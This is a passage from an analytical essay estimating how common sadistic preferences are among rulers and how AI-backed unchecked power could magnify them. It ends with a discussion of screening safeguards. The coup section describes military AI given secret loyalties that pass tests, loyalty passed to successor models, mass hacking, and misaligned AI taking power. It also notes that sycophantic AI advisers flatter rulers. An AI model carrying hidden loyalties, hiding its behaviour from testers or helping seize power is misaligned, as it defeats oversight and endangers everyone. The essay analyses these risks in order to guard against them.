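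However, the candidates and students answered different questionnaires. An appendix, *Additional information on the development and the psychometric characteristics*, explains that the researchers left out statements too harsh to put to politicians. Milder statements raise the average, as they did on the SD4. One of the six statements was "I want my rivals to fail", which anyone running for office has a reason to agree with. Among 117 city councillors, scores on statements of this kind correlated at 0.66 with scores on a longer set of D statements, so the two measures overlap but aren't interchangeable.

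How sadistic the candidates look also depends heavily on the comparison group. Their average was almost the same as that of visitors to the dark factor website (2.49) and well above that of the British participants in the boredom experiment (1.85). The website probably attracts people who suspect they have a dark side, and the British sample was unusually kind, so the true gap between candidates and ordinary adults could be anywhere from zero to about 0.7 points.

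None of the six statements measured sadism, and Maier and colleagues note that nobody had yet studied everyday sadism in politicians. But the candidates' sadism can be roughly estimated from their D scores. If D and sadism correlate at 0.75, as assumed earlier, and the whole gap between the candidates and the students is real, the candidates would be about 0.5 to 0.75 standard deviations more sadistic than the students. Between 6% and 10% of the candidates would then be extreme sadists, three to five times the usual 2%. If there is no real gap, the figure stays at 2%.

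Darker candidates were not more likely to win. Winners scored slightly lower than losers, and the difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for other personality traits. Sitting members scored no higher than challengers, though they were less likely to reply to the survey. More than a third of the respondents represented small parties with no seats, so the survey is better evidence about who runs for office than about who governs.

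### Psychopathy in business

Researchers have studied psychopathy in powerful people much more than sadism. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 people and estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths. The rate was 1.9% in community samples and 12.9% in samples from organisations.

The 12.9% figure is a weak basis for claims about leaders. It comes from three samples totaling 668 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.2% to 24.7%. One sample was the staff of an Australian advertising agency, nearly half of them in low-level jobs. Another was 261 supply-chain professionals, 21% of whom had "clinically significant" psychopathic traits, according to the Australian Psychological Society. The threshold in that study was only 1.5 standard deviations above average, which about 7%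 of people would exceed if scores were normally distributed.

The third sample is the most relevant, because it included senior people and used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), the standard clinical instrument. *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) studied 203 American managers and professionals whose companies had picked them for leadership training. Eight of them (3.9%) reached the usual cut-off for psychopathy. On scores converted to a shorter version of the checklist, their average was slightly lower than that of a community sample, but 5.9% reached the level for possible psychopathy, compared with 1.2% of the community sample.

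Psychopathy was not associated with rank among these managers. Managers with higher psychopathy scores tended to be rated better at communication (a correlation of 0.33) but much worse at teamwork (−0.71), and to get poorer performance appraisals (−0.41). Some psychopathic managers had still become directors or vice-presidents. Babiak rated all the managers' psychopathy himself after talking to their bosses and colleagues, so a bad reputation at work could have raised someone's score.

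A much larger analysis of 92 studies by Landay, Harms and Credé also found only a weak link. People with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders (Medical Xpress, 2018). Writing for SPSP, they say the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath, but that organisations fail to screen out men with such tendencies. They found that women with the same tendencies were penalised.

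Psychopathy is also a poor substitute for sadism. If the two correlate at 0.58, about 16% of people above a psychopathy threshold that 4.5% of adults pass would be extreme sadists, compared with about 1.3% of everyone else. In a profession where 12.9% of people passed that threshold, the share of extreme sadists would be:

0.129 × 16% + 0.871 × 1.3% ≈ 3.2%

A psychopathy rate nearly three times as high would therefore make extreme sadism only 1.6 times as common. With the correlation of 0.24 from forensic samples, extreme sadism would be about 1.2 times as common. With the higher correlation and the community rate of 1.9% instead of 4.5%, it would be a little over twice as common.

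### What keeps cruel people out

Many people with dark traits ruin their own chances of gaining power. Sanz-García and colleagues collected figures based on the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist, which put the rate of psychopathy at about 1.2% of adults in the general population, compared with 15.7% of male and 10.3% of female prisoners in North America. The gap is partly due to the checklist itself, which counts juvenile delinquency and other criminal behaviour. Still, someone imprisoned for a violent crime as a young adult is unlikely to lead a country later.

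People high in psychopathy or Machiavellianism also tend to perform worse at work, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behaviors*, which covers 245 samples. A newer analysis of 166 samples, described in PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, also links psychopathy to poor performance. Alliances are harder for people high in either trait, because they are less motivated to build and keep good relationships (Jonason and Zeigler-Hill, 2018, *The fundamental social motives that characterize dark personality traits*). Sadistic people make worse first impressions too, as described earlier.

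These obstacles mostly stop people who can't control themselves. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that the most dangerous people combine cruelty and manipulativeness with good impulse control. Such people avoid prison, have no reason to see a therapist and can pretend to be selfless. The average sadist may therefore be less likely than other people to gain power, but a patient and charming one is more likely to. Published studies can't show how many sadists are like this, because those who hide their sadism well aren't counted.

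Even people who have done enormous harm in high office don't always meet the clinical threshold for psychopathy. WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* describes six chief executives involved in some of the largest fraud cases in history. All scored above average on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) but below the cut-off for psychopathy.

### Judging dictators from a distance

The most direct evidence about rulers comes from people who knew or studied them. The psychologists Frederick Coolidge and Daniel Segal asked such people to complete a personality disorder questionnaire about two dictators. Five academic experts rated Hitler for *Understanding Madmen* (2007), written with Felicia Davis. Eleven Iraqis who had lived under Saddam Hussein's rule rated him for *Was Saddam Hussein Like Adolf Hitler?* (2007). Both men scored high for sadistic, paranoid, antisocial and narcissistic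 personality disorder.

The ratings are less informative about sadism than they seem. The criteria for sadistic personality disorder didn't require pleasure in others' suffering, so a dictator who ran torture chambers purely to stay in power could easily meet them. The raters also knew what these men had done, and the Iraqis among them had reason to hate Saddam. Agreement between raters doesn't rule out this bias, because they could all have inferred sadism from the same crimes.

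*The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) used a broader sample of political leaders, including 14 autocrats, rated by scholars of politics and elections. The autocrats scored higher than the other leaders on the dark triad, but the ratings did not cover sadism. The sample of autocrats was also small and included only those who had stood in elections, which leaves out many of the most repressive rulers.

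Experts may judge politicians more harshly than politicians judge themselves. Maier and colleagues cite a similar study in which experts gave 49 leading candidates from 22 countries an average dark triad score of 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. On a scale from 1 to 5, that would be 3.6, far above the German candidates' 2.50. Top politicians may have that much darker personalities than people who run for state parliaments, but the experts had mostly seen them campaigning, when politicians attack their opponents.

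Some historical accounts describe rulers enjoying cruelty. Althaus and Baumann cite reports that Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture and that Mao liked watching it and imitating the victims. They also quote Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who said Hitler loved a film showing the hanging of the men who tried to kill him in 1944 and had it shown repeatedly. If these accounts are true, Mao's behaviour is hard to explain as a means of staying in power, while Hitler's looks like conditional sadism towards people who had tried to kill him. But Speer spent decades distancing himself from Hitler, and the account of Mao comes from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday that many historians consider unreliable.

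Althaus and Baumann name ten dictators who they think clearly had dark traits. This list can't show how common sadism is among dictators, because nobody has assessed all the others in the same way. If there were, say, 500 dictators in the twentieth century, ten sadists would be 2% of them, which is no more than chance would produce. Althaus and Baumann also warn that historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, and they point to autocrats who seem to have been fairly benevolent, such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore.

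Some psychiatrists describe the worst tyrants as malignant narcissists. In Otto Kernberg's definition, this combines narcissistic personality disorder, antisocial behaviour, a paranoid outlook and ego-syntonic sadism, meaning cruelty that the person accepts as part of who they are. Malignant narcissism has never been an official diagnosis. Because sadism is part of the definition, calling a dictator a malignant narcissist assumes he is sadistic and gives no independent evidence of it.

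The political scientist Betty Glad used the idea in *Why Tyrants Go Too Far* (2002) to connect the two explanations for cruelty among rulers. She argued that such a person's ruthlessness and grandiosity help him gain power. Once his power is nearly absolute, nobody can correct him, and he acts out fantasies he once had to restrain. This is plausible, but the biographies of these rulers would also fit a man who became sadistic only after he gained power. Researchers need to give people power at random to tell the two possibilities apart.

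### Does power make people crueller?

In *The Destructive Nature of Power Without Status* (2012), Fast, Halevy and Galinsky tested how power and status affect people's willingness to humiliate others. They randomly assigned participants to a role that others respected or looked down on, and gave them a lot of control over a partner or very little. Participants then chose what the partner would have to do to qualify for a $50 prize draw, from harmless tasks such as telling a joke to humiliating ones such as barking like a dog. People with power but a low-status role chose more humiliating tasks than any other group. Power did not have this effect on people in respected roles.

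This result fits a resentful prison guard better than a ruler, who usually has plenty of flatterers. It might also fit a dictator who feels that the old elite despises him. Humiliating people is closer to sadism than taking their money is, but the experiment doesn't show whether participants enjoyed humiliating others or did it to make up for feeling disrespected.

A later paper, *When the Bases of Social Hierarchy Collide* (2016), reports five further studies, some in real workplaces, that found more conflict and demeaning treatment around people with power but little status. Three of its four authors had run the original experiment, so an exact replication by an independent team would be stronger evidence. The two mock-prison studies described earlier also gave some people power at random, and their results contradict each other.

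In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015), leaders decided how much real money they and their followers would receive, and could take more for themselves by choosing options that left the group as a whole worse off. In the first study, of 478 people, leaders with more followers or more options chose these selfish payouts more often. In the second, of 240 people, leaders decided repeatedly, and corruption was highest among those with both a lot of power and high testosterone. More honest people were less corrupt at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power over time.

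The second study therefore replicates the main finding in a new sample, though the testosterone result needs more support because it depends on a combination of two factors. Both studies measure greed, because the leaders profited from the harm and nothing suggests they would have chosen it without the profit.

Other research suggests that the effects of power depend on what people were like before they had it. *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles et al., 2012) found that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their sense of who they were, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. *Power, Distress, and Compassion* (Van Kleef et al., 2008) had pairs of strangers tell each other about painful experiences. People who felt more powerful in everyday life responded with less distress and compassion, which is a sign of callousness. But the researchers didn't assign the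 power, so callous people may have felt more powerful to begin with.

These experiments are reasonable evidence that power makes some people more selfish and more willing to humiliate others, but almost no evidence that it makes people want suffering for its own sake. They also last only about an hour, and participants know that an experimenter is in charge. A ruler can spend decades among people who are afraid to contradict him, and can order violence many times. If former fighters learned to enjoy violence by committing it, a ruler might learn to enjoy it too, though he usually orders it from a distance rather than committing it himself.

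### How much more common sadism may be

The table lists estimates of how much more common extreme sadism would be among people with power. They account only for who gains power, because the experiments give no usable figure for how much power itself increases sadism.

| Evidence | Main assumption | Times as common as in the population |
|---|---|---|
| Houston's students | Power goes to the 1% who want it most | About 4 |
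| German candidates compared with students | The whole gap is real and reflects sadism | 3 to 5 |
| German candidates compared with website visitors | The two questionnaires are comparable | About 1 |
| Psychopathy in organisations | Sadism rises only as far as psychopathy does | 1.2 to 1.6 |

A defensible estimate is that strong sadistic preferences are one to five times as common among rulers as among adults in general, and the lower half of that range is more likely for politicians in democracies. If 1% of adults had such a preference, between 1% and 5% of rulers would have one. The ratio could be below one if poor self-control keeps most sadists out of power. It could be above five where people gain power through purges or civil war, since ruthlessness is more useful there and a reputation for cruelty may help.

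The evidence for this range is very weak. It consists of data about students and about candidates, most of whom lost, and of correlations between sadism and other traits that may not hold among people at the top. The range could easily change if researchers did one good study asking former colleagues of many rulers, including unremarkable ones, about specific cruel acts and signs of enjoyment.

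## What unchecked AI-backed power could do with sadistic preferences

Stalin reportedly gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners, but he needed interrogators to follow them, and his rule ended with his death in 1953. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin with AI that does whatever he wants and a way to copy his mind onto a computer, so he never has to die. He might gain control of the Earth and eventually much of the universe, with nobody left to restrain his sadism.

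### From a cruel ruler to suffering on a vast scale

Several things would have to go wrong before one person's sadism could cause that much suffering. Someone with a strong sadistic preference would have to gain control, and perhaps 1% to 5% of rulers have such a preference. AI would have to replace the soldiers, guards and officials who might refuse cruel orders. The ruler's control would have to last, and creating suffering would have to take few enough resources that it could be done in enormous amounts.

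Refusals by a few people rarely stop a regime. The police battalion in occupied Poland carried out the Józefów massacre even though 10% to 20% of the men assigned to shoot avoided doing so. Refusal by most of an army or workforce is far more dangerous to a ruler. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that AI could remove this danger. If machines do all the economic and military work, the regime's opponents have no labour to withhold and no force to use, so strikes and uprisings achieve nothing.

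AI could also remove what ended the worst regimes of the past. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on how dogma and hatred could shape the far future, internal protest has not overthrown the most totalitarian governments. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, and foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. A ruler's death would no longer end his rule if a machine preserved his mind or values, and no foreign army could invade if he controlled the whole world.

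The amount of suffering he could then cause depends heavily on whether digital minds are possible, which nobody knows. If they are, a ruler could copy a suffering mind as easily as a file and might run it much faster than a human brain. At a thousand times human speed, eight million copies would have as much experience in one year as the eight billion people now alive. Without digital minds, he would have to feed, house and guard his victims, which would limit their number even if machines did the work.

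*Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) lists ways a malevolent person could gain control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a human can. This person could run a company that develops AGI, perhaps with information stolen from a more advanced competitor. Or they could take over the leading company's AI, either by breaking in or by using authority they already have over it as a key employee or a politician.

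In some of Buhler's scenarios, the AI ends up with worse goals than the person had. An attacker might reverse the goals of a benevolent AI, so that one that aimed for as much welfare as possible would aim for as much misery as possible. An AI might also work out what its owner would want after ideal reflection and arrive at something crueller than he wants now. Buhler's later essay adds that training could give an AI sadistic preferences of its own.

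Because all the steps have to happen, their chances multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that AI gives one person unchecked power, a 3% chance that this person has a strong sadistic preference, a 50% chance that their control lasts for centuries, and a 10% chance that they use it to create suffering on a vast scale. The overall chance is:

0.1 × 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00015, or about 1 in 6,700

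Only the 3% figure is based on any data, and there isn't much. The last figure is especially uncertain, because researchers have studied people who blast a stranger with noise, not people who could torture billions. Althaus and Baumann call specific scenarios like theirs speculative, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* says it isn't clear how large the problem is compared with others. Even a small probability could matter a great deal if the result were millions of years of suffering.

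### How AI could let a few people take power

A coup normally needs many helpers, or at least many people who stand aside. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group could use AI to seize power. A plot that needed anything like the 130,000 people the Manhattan Project employed at its peak would be very hard to keep secret. A few people directing millions of AI workers would have far fewer colleagues who might object or reveal the plot.

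80,000 Hours describes three ways to carry out a coup with military AI. A government could train the systems to obey the head of state even when he breaks the law. A company or a foreign power could give them secret loyalties, so that they behave normally in tests but serve someone else during a coup. These systems could pass the loyalty on to the next generation of AI they help build. Finally, hackers could disable many military systems at once or take them over.

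Hacking has become a more realistic route since 2025. In spring 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, was too dangerous for public release. It gave access to a small set of customers and to partners such as Apple and Google, who were to use it to strengthen their defences. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that models like this reduce the number of people needed to cause serious political disruption. It also raises the concern that a private company is deciding who gets a strategically important capability and who can defend themselves against it. However, Mythos is mainly evidence about disrupting a government, which is much easier than replacing it and ruling for decades.

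Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and most people get richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. Qureshi, who interviewed her, summarises the worry as whether elections would still matter. This route may be somewhat less likely than a coup to put sadists in power. 80,000 Hours thinks people willing to seize power are quite likely to have other bad traits, whereas someone could become an oligarch mainly by owning the right company at the right time.

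There are good reasons to doubt that any of this will happen. AI companies may stay close enough that none gets a decisive lead. Most people who are powerful today would lose out if someone else took everything, so they have a strong incentive to prevent it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus of a 74% chance that the world will still have several major powers after transformative AI. Even in that world, a cruel ruler might be secure in his own territory. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons help deter intervention.

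A plotter also has to trust his AI. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup leader would struggle to find people to supervise his AI, because most would oppose his plans, and that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) could take power for itself. This might deter some plotters and defeat others. But if the AI did hand power back to the leader, that would suggest it was obedient, and he would need an obedient AI to carry out cruel orders.

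A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have less reason to be brutal, since autocrats torture dissidents partly to stay in power. Both 80,000 Hours and Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) make this point, and it is a good reason to expect less instrumental cruelty. It doesn't apply to someone who wants suffering for its own sake. If security removes the practical reasons for torture, sadism and hatred will account for a larger share of the torture that remains.

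The same Forethought note tentatively suggests that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by a human, partly because humans are more likely to act out of sadism or revenge, while developers try to train such motives out of AI. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* replies that he and others had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover is probably better in expectation. They could be right about the average even if Forethought is right about the worst cases, because most people like friendship, games and love, and a human ruler might preserve these where an AI with strange goals would not.

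### One ruler or a small group

AI might give power to a group instead of one person, such as a company's board or a military council. If each member independently has a chance *p* of having a strong sadistic preference, the chance that a group of *n* includes at least one sadist is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For sadists to form a majority of five people, there have to be at least three of them, which has a chance of:

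10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

| Chance that each member is sadistic | At least one in a group of five | At least one in a group of twenty | Majority of a group of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% | 33% | About 0.01% |
| 6% | 27% | 71% | About 0.2% |

The 2% is within the range estimated for rulers, and the 6% is slightly above it.

A group of rulers is more likely than a single ruler to include a sadist, but much less likely to be controlled by sadists. How much this reduces the danger depends on how the members share power. A sadist needs allies if the group votes on everything, but he can cause enormous suffering on his own if each member has his own territory and AI systems and the others leave him alone.

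A sadist's allies don't have to be sadists. They may not care, or may want his vote on something else. Suppose that 2% of people are sadistic and another 10% are callous enough to go along with them. The chance that a group of five includes at least one sadist, and that sadists and callous people together form a majority, is about 0.6%. That is low, but roughly 80 times the chance of a sadistic majority.

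These figures assume that members' characters are independent of one another, which is unrealistic. A cruel leader may choose other cruel people, while a decent leader may avoid them. Members may also pick up cruelty from one another, as the Slovak pupils did when they followed destructive classmates. Suppose that in one group in 20, each member has a 40% chance of being sadistic, and that the other 19 groups have no sadists. The average chance that a member is sadistic is still 2%. But the chance that a group of five includes a sadist falls from 9.6% to 4.6%, while the chance of a sadistic majority rises roughly 200-fold, from about 0.008% to 1.6%.

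A group that shares power may also give way to a single ruler. Stalin began as one of several Soviet leaders and repeatedly turned on former comrades. If one member can use AI to get rid of the others, the outcome depends on who is most willing to do so, and that person is unlikely to be the kindest member of the group.

### Suffering that nobody sees

A sadist who enjoys only the suffering he watches would be limited by his time. If he watched one victim at a time for 16 hours a day over 50 years, he would see 292,000 hours of suffering, or about 33 years. He could watch a crowd instead, but he couldn't pay attention to billions of people, and he would gain nothing from suffering on a planet he never thought about.

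Buhler suggests that one sign of sadism, as opposed to spite, is wanting to see the suffering or otherwise be certain that it happened. A ruler could get that certainty by reading a report, which is much easier than watching every victim. Laboratory evidence suggests that knowing can be enough on a small scale. In the noise experiments described earlier, participants enjoyed hurting people they couldn't see, and more sadistic participants enjoyed it more when researchers told them they had caused a migraine.

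No experiment has tested whether people enjoy hearing about a thousand victims more than about one. People's pity often grows very little as the number of victims rises, which is called scope neglect, and sadistic pleasure may be similar. If so, a ruler who enjoys cruelty might be satisfied with tormenting a few people. That would be horrible for them, but too small in scale to be a suffering risk in the usual sense.

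A desire for others to suffer may be more dangerous when it doesn't depend on enjoying their suffering. Someone who thinks traitors deserve endless pain can want it for every traitor, including those he will never see, because his aim is their suffering rather than any feeling of his own. The number of victims then depends on how many people he thinks deserve it.

The need for certainty could also protect digital minds, at least from sadists. Buhler notes that a sadist has no reason to target something he believes can't feel, such as a plant or a chatbot. A ruler who thinks computers can't suffer would therefore get no sadistic satisfaction from torturing programs, but he would also have no reason to treat them well. If he were wrong, they might suffer from his indifference.

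### Whether the desire runs out

Most desires weaken as people satisfy them, and someone who has tortured a hundred people may care little about the next. This doesn't necessarily limit the number of victims, because the cost also matters. Suppose that a ruler's satisfaction from *N* victims is *a* × ln(*N*), which means that each tenfold increase pleases him equally, and that each victim costs him *c* in resources he could have used for something else. He will keep adding victims until the extra satisfaction from one more, *a*/*N*, equals the cost:

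*N* = *a*/*c*

If harming each victim takes a millionth of the resources it once did, he will want a million times as many victims, even though he hardly cares about each additional one. If he is instead completely satisfied after 100 victims, he will stop at 100 however few resources each one takes. The number of victims therefore depends heavily on whether his desire weakens or stops altogether.

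The evidence can't settle this. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others’ Pain* interprets the 2013 noise experiment as a sign that sadists are intrinsically motivated to hurt innocent people, but we can infer little from a few minutes of extra work about how much suffering anyone wants. The low mood that sadistic people reported after hurting someone, described earlier, could lead them to want either more suffering or less.

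According to Speer, Hitler watched the film of the 1944 plotters' executions over and over. If this is true, it suggests one limit on how many people a sadistic ruler would hurt, since he could enjoy a recording many times without new victims. A ruler with a large archive, or with convincing simulations that feel nothing, might not need anyone else to suffer. But the recordings might eventually bore him, and he would reject the simulations if he insisted on being certain that the suffering was real.

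If a ruler lived long enough, even a modest sadistic desire would be dangerous. One new victim a week for a million years comes to about 52 million people. With automation, a brief desire could also be dangerous. A ruler who was furious for one afternoon could order a machine to punish his enemies forever, then lose interest. A human torturer might get tired or quietly stop, but an obedient machine would continue until someone told it not to, so a passing state could do as much harm as a lasting trait.

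### Reflection and advice

A ruler with centuries to think might come to regret his cruelty. There is even a philosophical argument that nobody could fully understand another person's suffering and still favour it. On this view, full understanding requires imagining the suffering from the inside, and pain imagined that vividly will seem bad to you too. The usual counterexample is an idealised Caligula, the Roman emperor with a reputation for sadism, who understands perfectly what his victims feel and enjoys it all the more. Even if the argument is correct, it offers limited protection, because a ruler can choose not to imagine his victims' suffering.

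Whether a ruler with unchecked power reflects on his values at all probably depends on what he believes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics are certain they are right, resist further reflection and try to make their current values permanent. Some might still endorse those values after careful thought. In a reply to a comment on the essay, a defender of it contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want power but have no particular wish for anyone to suffer forever. Pure conquerors would in principle be open to reflection and compromise.

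Conditional sadism could end if the person stopped holding the belief behind it, for example if a ruler learned that the minority he hates never betrayed the country. Someone who just likes seeing people in pain has no factual mistake to correct. People with high dark factor scores also tend to care less about being kind, so many of them may not look for reasons to change.

AI advisers could push a ruler toward cruelty or away from it. Forethought describes current AI models as more patient, honest and selfless than people. A ruler who listened to such an adviser might learn that an alleged plot was imaginary, or that he would lose nothing by showing mercy. Forethought also warns that future systems may spend much more of their training on finishing tasks and relatively less on being kind, which could make them less likely to tell him such things.

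AI advisers might also learn to flatter. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that many language models tend to agree with their users, and that this has contributed to delusions in some people. A flattering adviser could give a suspicious ruler persuasive arguments that each of his rivals was a traitor, and then that their families were too. 80,000 Hours worries that AI companies could bias the advice everybody else receives, so that people don't notice how much power they are losing.

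A ruler who can choose or retrain his advisers seems more likely to get flattery than honest criticism, since people tend not to keep advisers who criticise them. He could also ignore good advice. An AI that could refuse his orders would be a far more useful safeguard than one that could only argue, but then his power would no longer be unchecked.

### Other sources of vast suffering

Indifference could cause enormous suffering without any sadist involved. Althaus and Baumann accept that many of the world's biggest problems come mainly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures to cooperate. Factory farming is the clearest example. It kills hundreds of billions of animals every year, according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, and hardly anyone involved wants them to suffer. If suffering digital minds turned out to be productive workers, a government or company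 could create huge numbers of them without wanting them to suffer. A sociology student argues in a comment on the same essay that long-term danger often comes from ways of thinking that everybody accepts as normal, rather than from open zealots.

The main reason to worry less about indifference is that an indifferent person would accept a painless alternative if it worked as well. As technology improves, cheaper animal-free meat or productive software that has no feelings could end the suffering even if nobody became kinder. Other people could also pay an indifferent ruler to change his methods. A sadist would refuse both offers because he wants the suffering. Still, if indifferent rulers were 20 times as common as sadistic ones, sadism would cause more expected suffering only if the average sadistic ruler caused more than 20 times as much as the average indifferent one. That is possible,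 but vast suffering seems more likely to come from indifference.

Retribution has the best survey evidence behind it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. Some respondents agreed that we should create hell if it didn't exist, chose "forever" when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserved this. These respondents made up 11% to 14% of those surveyed in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

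Someone answering at random would rarely give all three answers, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the result. But the national figures are imprecise. If each country had about 180 respondents, each figure could easily be off by five percentage points. Approving of hell in a survey is also much easier than creating one, and many respondents may have imagined a perfectly just God in charge of it. Many retributivists would reject endless pain because it is hard to reconcile with proportionate punishment.

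Even so, these preferences are far more common than unconditional sadism appears to be, and they are preferences for the worst kind of suffering. If 11% of people held them, a random group of five would have a 1.1% chance of containing a majority who did. At 25%, the chance would be 10%. Some of these respondents have a conditional sadistic preference in this report's terms, so the dangers of retribution and sadism partly overlap.

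The case for worrying about ideological hatred comes mainly from history. The essay classifies fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800, and attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical actors. It estimates, very roughly, that 500 million to a billion people hold fanatical views today. A fanatic may also be more ambitious than a sadist, who can torment people within a single building. Hitler, for example, wanted a Reich that would last a thousand years.

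These figures don't show that ideology matters more than personality. They depend on the essay's own classification of which atrocities were fanatical, and they count deaths, an imperfect measure of suffering. Stalin, Mao and Hitler were also fanatics with dark traits, so the same deaths support both explanations. Althaus and Baumann point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did much less harm. Cruel leaders can also make an ideology crueller, and people with dark traits are more likely to support extremist violence. The most dangerous combination is probably a cruel leader and an ideology that singles out people for his followers to hate or his machines to target.

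Threats could cause vast suffering even if nobody wanted it. If two powerful groups were competing for territory and one cared deeply about the welfare of digital minds, the other could threaten to create billions of suffering minds unless it gave way. If the threatened group refused, the other might carry out the threat to make its next one credible. The more a group cares about suffering, the more effective such threats are against it.

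Unlike the danger from sadism itself, the danger from threats mostly disappears if one person controls everything, since he has nobody left to bargain with. It is greatest when several powers survive, which is the more likely outcome according to the Metaculus forecast. Sadism would make threats more dangerous then. Most people would lose something by carrying out a threat to torture, so an opponent might not believe them. A sadist would enjoy carrying it out, which makes his threat easier to believe, and he might go ahead even after getting what he asked for.

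## Which safeguards the evidence supports

A sadist can carry out a threat or a cruel order only if he has power and nobody stops him. Some safeguards would keep such people out of power, others would limit what anyone in power can do, and a few would protect possible victims directly. Nobody has tested any of them on sadistic rulers, so the case for each rests on evidence about students, fighters, managers and AI models.

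### Testing people before they get power

Suppose that 10,000 people want jobs in which they could control powerful AI, and that 2% of them have a strong sadistic preference. They all take a personality test with a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the people who have the preference, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it passes 90% of those who don't. If everyone answers honestly, the results are:

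| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sadistic preference | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No such preference | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Everyone | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only 14% of the people flagged (160 of 1,140) have the preference, so it would be wrong to call anyone a sadist based on this test. The test seems more useful for choosing among candidates when there are plenty of them. Rejecting everyone it flags, about one candidate in nine, lowers the share of sadists from 2% of all candidates to 0.45% of those remaining (40 of 8,860).

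Real tests would probably do worse. Nobody knows the sensitivity of any questionnaire for everyday sadism, because none has a validated cut-off. To be this accurate, a test's scores would have to correlate at about 0.75 with people's true levels of sadism, assuming both follow a normal curve. Bodily measures are harder to fake, but the startle response correlated at only about 0.2 with sadism scores. With a correlation of 0.2, a test that flagged 1,140 people would catch about 46 of the 200 sadists, compared with 23 if the employer picked the same number at random.

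Anyone can lie on a questionnaire, and a sadist who badly wants power has a strong reason to. If half of the 160 lied successfully, 120 sadists would pass and make up 1.3% of the remaining candidates, not much better than with no test. The successful liars would also tend to be patient and cunning, which would make them more dangerous than the people the test caught.

Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop measures that people can't manipulate, perhaps by using brain imaging to look for pleasure at the sight of pain. But they say researchers would have to develop such a measure on diagnosed psychopaths, who probably differ from those who have avoided diagnosis.

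Althaus and Baumann argue that a trusted test could still turn private suspicions of malevolence into common knowledge. Many people suspected that Hitler, Mao and Stalin were malevolent, but saying so was dangerous, and others could dismiss the accusation as slander. Their argument seems optimistic about elections, since a candidate's supporters would probably say that the test was rigged. It is more plausible within a company or a ministry, and Althaus and Baumann think a good test would be valuable even if only a few organisations used it. They would particularly want to screen the people whose feedback trains advanced AI, because those people could influence its values.

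### What records and subordinates can reveal

Background checks examine what someone has done, which is harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire. For a top-secret security clearance in the United States, investigators interview a person's current and former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbours, and review medical and psychiatric records. Althaus and Baumann point out that people accept this intrusion because the stakes are high. The stakes could be much higher for someone who would control an advanced AI system.

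Background checks can miss sadistic preferences because many people have never had a chance to be cruel with impunity. Lieutenant Gnade took his men away from a shooting the year before he had old men beaten ahead of the massacre at Łomazy. An investigator who looked into him between those events might have thought well of him. The most useful records probably show how a candidate treated people at his or her mercy, such as prisoners, patients, junior staff or children. How someone treats a boss or a business partner reveals much less, because they can retaliate.

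For the same reason, subordinates are probably better witnesses than friends. In Babiak and colleagues' study, managers with high psychopathy scores got poor ratings for teamwork, which suggests colleagues notice something. But that study didn't measure sadism, and no published study shows how accurately subordinates can recognise it. Althaus and Baumann warn that malevolent people may have charmed former colleagues, or may bribe them to lie. Subordinates can also invent cruelty to get rid of a demanding boss. Asking several people separately about specific acts would make it harder to lie for or against a boss.

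Combining two checks could help a good deal if their errors affected different people. Suppose a background check is as accurate as the personality test and its errors are unrelated. Rejecting only people who fail both would exclude 128 sadists and 98 others. Most of those rejected would then be sadists, but 72 sadists would get through. Rejecting people who fail either would let only eight sadists through, but would also exclude 1,862 people who don't have the preference. In practice the errors would overlap, since somebody who can fool a test may also have fooled his friends.

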